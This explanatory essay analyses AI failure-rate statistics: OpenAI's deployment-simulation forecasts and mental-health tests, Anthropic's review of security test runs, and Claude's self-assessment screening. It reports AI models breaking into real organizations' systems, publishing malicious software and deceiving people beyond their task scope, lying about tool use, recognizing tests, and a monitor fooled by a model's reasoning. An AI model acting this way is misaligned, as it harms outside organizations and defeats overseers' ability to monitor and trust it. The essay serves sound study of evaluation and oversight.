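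OpenAI's older tests graded only the last reply of a conversation, but for its simulated conversations it reports the share of all replies that comply with its policies. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models complied in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, a person who receives 20 replies would have an 18% chance of at least one violation if each reply failed independently. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so fewer people would be affected, but each would receive more bad replies. A rate per conversation would show how many people received a bad reply.

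### Outside tests and criticism

Independent testers have also built sets of difficult conversations. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 variants of AI models, using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make them realistic. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggle with less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar result, that leading chatbots mostly avoid dangerous answers but struggle when the risk is subtle or emerges slowly.

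These results matter for q as well as r. A detector is also likely to miss subtle cases, so a live failure rate that counts only detected messages would leave out many of the conversations that models handle worst.

OpenAI's newest public test, MentalHealthBench, is meant to cover ordinary distress as well as emergencies. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, it has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies and 53.5% are not acute. An OpenAI model did the grading. OpenAI cautions that the mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT. An average score would therefore depend on the mix OpenAI chose, and would not predict the number of bad replies in real use or the failure rate in emergencies.

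Much of the outside criticism concerns OpenAI's control over what gets measured. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified the conversations, had not explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse, and had not committed to regular updates. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, has said more generally that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company" (quoted by Santa Clara University). This is a fair worry, although OpenAI chose to publish the October figures even though they were unflattering.

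In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average gives little information about the small group that parents worry about. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have stopped without the reminder.

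On the same day, Common Sense Media published a test using more than a dozen accounts it had created. When these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all. The sample is too small for a precise failure rate, but every account was in the high-stakes group. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that it had kept some accounts linked for long enough, and that alerts came through only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

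## OpenAI's forecasts of how often ChatGPT will misbehave

An all-traffic failure rate is most useful to a developer before it releases a model, while it can still retrain the model or hold it back. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced a method for forecasting such rates called Deployment Simulation. The researchers use an unreleased model to replay real ChatGPT conversations and count how often it misbehaves. Because they also compared their forecasts with what happened after release, the paper is the strongest evidence that all-traffic rates are worth measuring.

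### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
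4. For each kind on the list, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions) labels every new reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 five messages about a broken boiler, and the draw picks the third. GPT-5.4 receives the first three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, then writes its own third reply. The simulation stops there, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

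The forecast estimates p for one kind of failure, because the sample contains harmful requests in roughly the proportion that people send them.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

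OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it filed forecasts publicly on March 6, improved the simulation after the release, and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, but not made entirely before the release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 combinations of category and release, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the real rates range from about one to several hundred per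 100,000. Anyone who knows that models invent facts far more often than they praise extremists could also get a high correlation.

Getting the direction of change right is a more demanding test of the forecast. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the difficult conversations from its system cards. Both methods cover nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, which gives 27 changes.

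| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation did much better on large changes, and both methods did little better than a coin toss on small ones. The key points of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* include the 92% (12 of 13) but omit that it applies only to large changes, which the article itself includes. The condition matters because a developer learns only after release which changes were large.

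Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses on large changes were for extremism. None of the models failed on any extremism prompt, so the set showed no change while the real rate moved by factors of 2.5 to 18. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. But a test on which no model fails gives poor warning of changes, so it seems fair to count the ties as misses.

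### Assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation did not beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, although Williams and colleagues had predicted, before seeing the data, that it would. The simulation gave the closer forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9.

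The rates below are per 100,000 replies. The simulation was closer in the first three rows, and the old rate was closer in the other four.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
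| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The overall result depends heavily on how the researchers scored the forecasts. Their score for a forecast p, given K flagged replies out of N, is

loss = −[K·ln p + (N−K)·ln(1−p)] / N

The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate K/N. Because K multiplies the first term, mistakes about frequent behaviors usually add much more to the loss than mistakes about rare ones. Fabricated facts moved the comparison about 73 times as far as extremism did. Fabricated facts, calculator hacking and lying about tools together account for over 90% of the simulation's net shortfall. The average score is therefore very weak evidence of whether the simulation did better or worse than the baseline on rare and severe categories.

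After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues also found two mistakes in their analysis that had both favored the simulation. One was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The other weakened the forecasts from the Challenging Prompts. The simulation beat those forecasts in 8 of 9 categories before the corrections (p = 0.006) and in 6 of 9 afterwards (p = 0.047). The researchers published both versions and wrote that the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

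### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. Their automated audit detected it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have warned OpenAI before release.

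The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behavior. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the observed rates, so any gap must come from the simulated environment, such as a search tool that doesn't respond as the live one does. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×, because the forecasts used conversations with an older model and people's requests change over time.

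Requests can also change while a single model is in use. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks.

The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that produced their simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. Tools are harder to simulate, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and OpenAI can't run an untested model on live systems. It therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools for about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When this model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5%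 of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that help, the rate was 11.6%.

Forecasts of disallowed content for GPT-5.4 were too low in 8 of 11 categories. Added together, they came to 222 flags per 100,000 replies, compared with 312 observed. A company deciding how many reviewers to hire could tolerate that 29% error. The forecasts in the system card, which OpenAI published before the release, were also low. They implied about 47 violations per 100,000 for harassment and 10 for emotional reliance, compared with observed rates of 63 and 32.

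OpenAI has found it difficult to keep checking its forecasts after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the simulation had changed too much since April for a fair comparison between the GPT-5.5 forecasts and real traffic. In April, OpenAI estimated 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and in July it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship. But when it simulated both models with the July method, the violation rates differed significantly only for sexual content (up from 0.05% to 0.07%) and mental health (down from 0.03% to 0.02%). Nearly all of the apparent sixfold fall in harassment must therefore come from the change in method. The newer simulation seems better, with a median error of 1.2× when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations.

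### Why difficult prompts forecast incidence badly

How often a failure occurs depends on how often people make each kind of request and how often the model fails on it. A set of prompts chosen for difficulty measures only the second, because it doesn't reflect how often people make those requests.

Suppose a difficult test set contains equal numbers of two kinds of request. Elaborate role-plays designed to extract abuse make up one message in a million of real traffic, and plain requests for insults make up one in a thousand. The old model fails on 40% of the role-plays and 1% of the plain requests, while the new model fails on 10% and 3%. The failure rate on the test set falls from 20.5% to 6.5%, but failures on these requests in real traffic nearly triple, from 10.4 to 30.1 per million messages.

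Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, even though the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

To turn difficult-prompt scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues plotted the scores of three earlier models against their real rates, fitted a line for each category on logarithmic scales, and read off a value for GPT-5.4. Each line was therefore based on only three points. For nonviolent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the difficult prompts, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

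The scores were also unstable. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of the prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing, and seven weeks later it reported 1.0%. OpenAI explains in general terms that it retests the latest version of each model and that results vary, but a line fitted to the March scores could hardly have given a good forecast. In the April card, OpenAI also attributed GPT-5.5's poor score for hate to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

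Models also often recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it said yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. This probably doesn't explain the poor forecasts from the Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations, but being harder to recognize is an advantage of the simulation over invented scenarios.

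Difficult prompts remain a useful test of how a model handles requests that have caused trouble before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports results on them, alongside a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Failures rarer than one in 200,000

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior at exactly that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, but 37% of such samples would contain no instance of it.

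This limit applies to p, so it can hide a very high r when the dangerous requests are rare enough. The table uses invented rates and assumes a sample of 200,000.

| Share of messages that are dangerous requests (q) | Model helps (r) | All-traffic rate (p) | Expected failures in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1 in 50,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 500,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 1 in a million | 0.2 |

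The model in the last row helps every person who asks, but there is an 82% chance that the sample contains no such request. The simulation would then show zero failures, the same result as for a model that always refused.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter limit for new kinds of misbehavior. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show none at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 or higher, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample that size would rule out rates above about 1 in 233,000. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice only behaviors that appear at least ten times. A behavior with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. They chose 0.5% to keep the chance of missing any new behavior below 5%, even if there were ten.

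The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behavior that appears ten times. The only evidence for this from these releases is that the audit caught calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

A larger sample can detect rarer failures, but it can still miss the most serious ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

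### The traffic OpenAI left out

Williams and colleagues sampled only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded:

- Temporary Chats
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations
- the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, except in the separate test on internal coding sessions
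- conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process

OpenAI says that its rates are most representative of the traffic that remains. It doesn't give the harmful share of the excluded traffic, so the effect of the exclusions has to be inferred. Someone planning a crime has a reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing, which would make q higher in the excluded traffic than in the sample. People with embarrassing medical or psychological problems have the same reason, so high-stakes queries may be underrepresented too. Enterprise traffic probably has a lower q, since few people plan crimes on an account that their employer controls. API traffic could have a higher or lower q, because it includes both routine bulk processing and whatever criminals automate.

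The effect could be large even if the excluded traffic is a small share of the total. Suppose it makes up 10% of all messages and one in 1,000 of those is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the sample. The overall harmful share is then 1.9 in 10,000. If the model fails equally often on harmful requests in both groups, the true rate of serious failures is almost twice the forecast.

The check after release wouldn't reveal this error, because it uses the same filters as the forecast. The median error of 1.5× measures how well OpenAI predicts failure rates in the traffic it samples. OpenAI could estimate the rates in excluded traffic without reading anyone's conversations by running an automated grader over that traffic and keeping only the totals, although even that might break promises it has made to some customers.

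### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

To estimate the rates of very rare failures, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, in which they would oversample conversations where failure is likely and then reweight the results. They didn't test this, but the arithmetic is simple.

Suppose there are 100 million conversations, and a classifier that takes little compute marks 100,000 as risky. OpenAI can regenerate and grade only 20,000 replies. A uniform sample of that size would include about 20 risky conversations. If the new model fails on 5% of risky conversations and never on the others, the sample would contain one failure on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none.

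If OpenAI instead takes 10,000 conversations from each group, it might find the following.

| Group | Conversations | Replies graded | Failures found | Conversations per graded reply | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| All others | 99,900,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 9,990 | 0 |

The raw failure rate in this sample is 500 out of 20,000, or 2.5%, which is far too high as an estimate for all traffic because half the sample is risky. The correction weights each failure by the number of conversations it represents. Each of the 500 failures represents ten conversations, which gives 5,000 failures in 100 million conversations, or 5 per 100,000. The sample also gives r for the risky group as 5%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. A uniform sample of the same size could have put r almost anywhere below 20%.

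The estimate of p improves much less, because the classifier may have missed some dangerous conversations. By the rule of three, if 10,000 replies sampled from the other group contain no failures, there could still be up to about 30,000 failures in that group, six times as many as in the risky group. One failure among those replies would have added 9,990 to the estimated total and tripled it. OpenAI would do better to add the risky sample to its usual uniform one. If 200,000 replies from ordinary conversations contain no failures, the upper limit for the other group falls to about 1,500.

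Reweighting also can't help with requests that don't appear in the old conversations. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, few people will have asked the predecessor to do it. Williams and colleagues say such risks need other kinds of test.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried replaying public ones. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations anonymously.

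The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For the three models in the main study's comparison, the WildChat forecasts had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 also appeared in the new replies at about its real rate.

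WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in six categories than in the rest. Sheahan and Carroll associate these six with agents, and they include lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Most people in 2023 did not use ChatGPT for long tasks with tools, so the conversations contain few opportunities for such failures.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four developers. They collected the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long, invented conversations to draw out deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to escape oversight. For the 11 models with scores on both, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the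 Petri results from release dates. GPT-5.4 Thinking might favor other OpenAI models, but replacing it with o3, also from OpenAI, hardly changed the order.

The agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of low-stakes conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. One is that ordinary conversations reveal a model's general tendency to behave well, which also determines how it acts when the stakes are high. If so, a developer could use all-traffic rates to compare models on serious risks that are too rare to appear in its samples. The other is that common faults, such as hallucination, agreeing too readily or refusing at the wrong times, largely determine Petri's overall score. In that case, Petri's average also dilutes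 severe failures, and the agreement is weak evidence about them.

A third possibility is that newer models do better on both tests. The tests would then rank the models similarly even if they measured unrelated abilities. Comparing models released at about the same time would help rule this out. To separate the first two explanations, someone could rank the models by Petri's severe failures alone and check whether the WildChat order still matches.

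## Anthropic's review of 141,006 security test runs

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 security test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. This is a very low failure rate, but many of those runs may have given Claude no opportunity to break into a real system.

Anthropic began the search two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. In each of the six runs, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access,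 but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments.

| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
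| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials leaked by one of them | Considered that the internet might be real, then talked itself out of it |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application after losing its intended target | Concluded that the company was real and stopped |

### One in 23,501

Six runs out of 141,006 is one in 23,501. The four Opus 4.7 runs repeated the same exercise and hit the same company, so it is also reasonable to count them as one incident. That makes three incidents, or one in 47,002 runs. If every run were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about one in 64,000 to one in 10,800 counting runs, and one in 228,000 to one in 16,000 counting incidents.

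Neither number is a containment failure rate. Containment fails whenever a supposedly sealed environment has a route to the internet, even if the model never uses it. The six runs are only those in which the model found such a route and then broke into something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a later check of the company's internal tests found other misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. Those were also containment failures, but a count of break-ins leaves them out.

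A model can also misbehave when containment has not failed. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

### Narrowing the denominator

Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as ones "where Claude could have obtained internet access", but doesn't say how many took place in the misconfigured environments. To learn how Claude behaves when a test environment accidentally lets it out, we would need to exclude the runs in which it had no way out, and perhaps narrow the group further.

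| Group of runs | Number of runs | Share that ended in a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude could have obtained internet access | 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| The environment had live access by mistake | Not published | Unknown |
| Claude used that access | Not published | Unknown |
| Claude came across a real organization's system | Not published | Unknown |
| Claude broke in | 6 | 100% |

The conditioning set here is the exposed runs, meaning those with accidental live access. So q is the share of runs that were exposed, and r is the share of exposed runs that ended in a break-in. The benign failure rate b should be almost exactly zero, because a model in a sealed environment can't reach a real organization unless it first breaks out. The formula then reduces to p = q·r, and only q is missing. The table below shows r for several invented numbers of exposed runs.

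| Exposed runs | Share exposed (q) | Break-ins per exposed run (r) | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.04% | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 600 | 0.4% | 1% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| 6,000 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.04% to 0.22% |
| 141,006 | 100% | 0.004% | 0.002% to 0.009% |

All four rows give the same p. In the last row, every environment was open to the internet, but Claude almost never abused its access. In the first row, containment almost always held, but Claude broke into something in one in ten exposed runs. Because q and r multiply to a fixed number, the review can't be evidence both that containment rarely failed and that Claude rarely misbehaved when containment failed.

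Even the exposed runs are a mixed group, because a model that solves its exercise quickly has little reason to look elsewhere. Opus 4.7 had trouble with its simulated target before it found the real company, and the research model's target had shut down. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when one isn't. If most exposed runs were solvable exercises, they would dilute r as sealed runs dilute p.

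### Looking only at the runs that went wrong

The opposite mistake is to use only the six runs as the denominator. All six ended in a break-in, so the failure rate would be 100%, as it would be for any model that had ever broken into anything.

The same selection also distorts less obvious statistics. In five of the six runs, Claude concluded that its target was real, and in four of those five it continued. That 80% is not a reliable estimate of how often Claude continues after realizing that it is attacking a real company. Anthropic was looking for break-ins, so the six runs exclude any in which Claude reached a real system, recognized it and left without breaking in.

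Suppose that Claude recognized a real system in 100 runs and left at once in 95 of them. It broke in during the other five and kept going in four of those. The review would find only those five and give a rate of 80%, although Claude carried on in only 4% of the 100 runs. The research model, which stopped, had also already broken in.

The sample is also tiny, and four of the five runs involved the same model, exercise and company. If the five runs were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five would be 28% to 99.5%, which would rule out that carrying on is rare among runs like these. At a true rate of 28%, four or more out of five would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 99.5%, four or fewer would be equally unlikely. Counting each model once gives one out of two, with an interval of 1% to 99%, which excludes almost no possible rate.

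In July Anthropic noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped. It wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but that it would need more tests to be confident. The caution was justified, because if one of the five runs was bound to stop and each was equally likely to be the one, there was a one in five chance that it would be the research model's.

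### Replaying the incidents

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, for which it had replayed the recorded runs many times from chosen points. The research model's decision to stop now looks lucky. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the point where the model had recognized a real company, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. With more actions, if each stretch of ten gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time. But if a model that carries on once tends to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

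The replays also suggest that runs in which the model knew the target was real are a poor group for calculating Opus 4.7's failure rate. In unmodified replays, it interacted with the real company's site 69% of the time, often only to read pages. With extra evidence that the company was real, the rate was 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently accepted that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had the company's permission. A more relevant group would be the runs in which the model had good reason to think it lacked permission.

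Mythos 5's stated beliefs predicted its actions poorly. In replays from one point in its run, stronger evidence that the internet was real increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88% of replays. It took the next step of the attack about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet made it abandon the real package registry. Anthropic wrote in July that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, but withdrew the claim in September because the claim relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

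Replays don't remove the selection problem, because they all start from runs that ended in a break-in. The model also sees what it has already done, which seems to make it more likely to continue. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits just before the next action, and 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic therefore ran new simulations from the beginning. On a simulated internet, Claude received exercises that it could solve only by going beyond their stated scope, so every run tested whether it would exceed that scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These actions included break-ins, deceiving people and planting malicious software.

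The 82% is about 19,000 times the all-run rate of one in 23,501, but it is not an estimate of r for the July runs. The AI system that staged the simulations was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions come up in real use, so the 82% can't be used to forecast failures there. Comparisons between models are more reliable, though the simulations could still exaggerate differences in how readily models suspect a test. Anthropic has since applied the approach more widely. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used resources from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more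 than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

### The fourth incident and 481 million transcripts

The July count missed an incident, as CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. One of them, from January 2026, contained the fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work, and the model went on to break into another organization's system.

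The total is now seven runs in four incidents. Dividing seven by 141,006 would be wrong, because the new run comes from outside the 141,006 and Anthropic hasn't said how many runs the first search missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security, training exercises and logs from subagents, which are helper copies that a model starts for part of a task. Seven out of 481 million is one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. Almost all of the difference comes from dilution. The unit also changed, because a single run with several subagents can produce several transcripts. The four incidents are the cases in which a model reached the open internet and went on to compromise someone's systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four only as models that "reached the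 open internet", which more than four runs did.

A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A web address can appear in a transcript without a live connection, so the 9.2 million is not a count of exposed runs.

The second search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is encouraging, but four out of four gives an exact 95% interval of 40% to 100% for the share of such incidents the search would catch, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The reviewer could also have a blind spot. When Anthropic tested one of its usual Claude-based monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about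 50%.

All four incidents came from one partner's environments, which The Next Web interprets as a problem in the test supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The shared source also makes the earlier confidence intervals too narrow, because the number of break-ins depends partly on a few configuration mistakes, each of which can expose many runs at once.

Anthropic did not publish the number of exposed runs in its July, August or September accounts, but METR may be able to supply it. In September Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic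 wrote in August. A November report on how AI speeds up Anthropic's own research is also separate from the investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If METR counts the exposed runs, it should also report how many exercises were impossible to solve, because these give a model a much stronger reason to look for another way out.

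## How Anthropic screens conversations for dangerous requests

Configuration records show which test runs had internet access, so someone with those records could count the exposed runs. Dangerous requests are harder to count because counting them means judging each conversation, and a company with millions of conversations leaves most of the judging to AI models. Their mistakes affect any failure rate the company calculates from their judgments. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed two large screening exercises, one that runs continuously and one that followed a mistake in the company's safeguards.

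### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a system called self-assessment. According to the Indian magazine Business Today, Claude evaluates the safety of a conversation right after replying. Its short assessment can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused the request. Users don't see the assessments, and a flag doesn't block anything. Anthropic uses the flags to find conversations worth investigating and separate filters to stop harmful replies in real time. The system has been running since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic, and every model since Claude Fable 5 includes it.

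Anthropic reported that, for Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a classifier using more compute had flagged. It flagged 94% of high-priority conversations, and its false positive rate was 1%.

The 78% measures agreement with the costlier classifier, not recall, which is the share of truly harmful items that a classifier catches. If the costlier classifier misses a harmful conversation, the 78% doesn't fall when self-assessment misses it too. Suppose the costlier classifier catches 80% of the truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 78% of those and none of the others. Self-assessment's recall is then about 62%. The 78% can also understate recall, because some of the 22% that Claude didn't flag may be innocent conversations that the costlier classifier flagged by mistake.

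A false positive rate is normally the share of harmless items that a classifier flags, although people sometimes use the term for the share of flags that are wrong. Business Today gives the 1% in the same sentence as the 94%, so it may apply only to high-priority flags. The calculations below use the normal meaning and apply the 1% to all flags.

### Why most flags would be false alarms

Suppose Claude has a million conversations and 100 of them are harmful, the same invented share as in the chatbot example at the start. Self-assessment would catch 78 of the 100 and wrongly flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or 9,999. Only 78 of the 10,077 flags, or 0.8%, would be right.

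In general, if R is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = q·R / (q·R + (1−q)·f)

With R = 78% and f = 1%, the result depends almost entirely on q, the harmful share.

| Harmful share of a million conversations (q) | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
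| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
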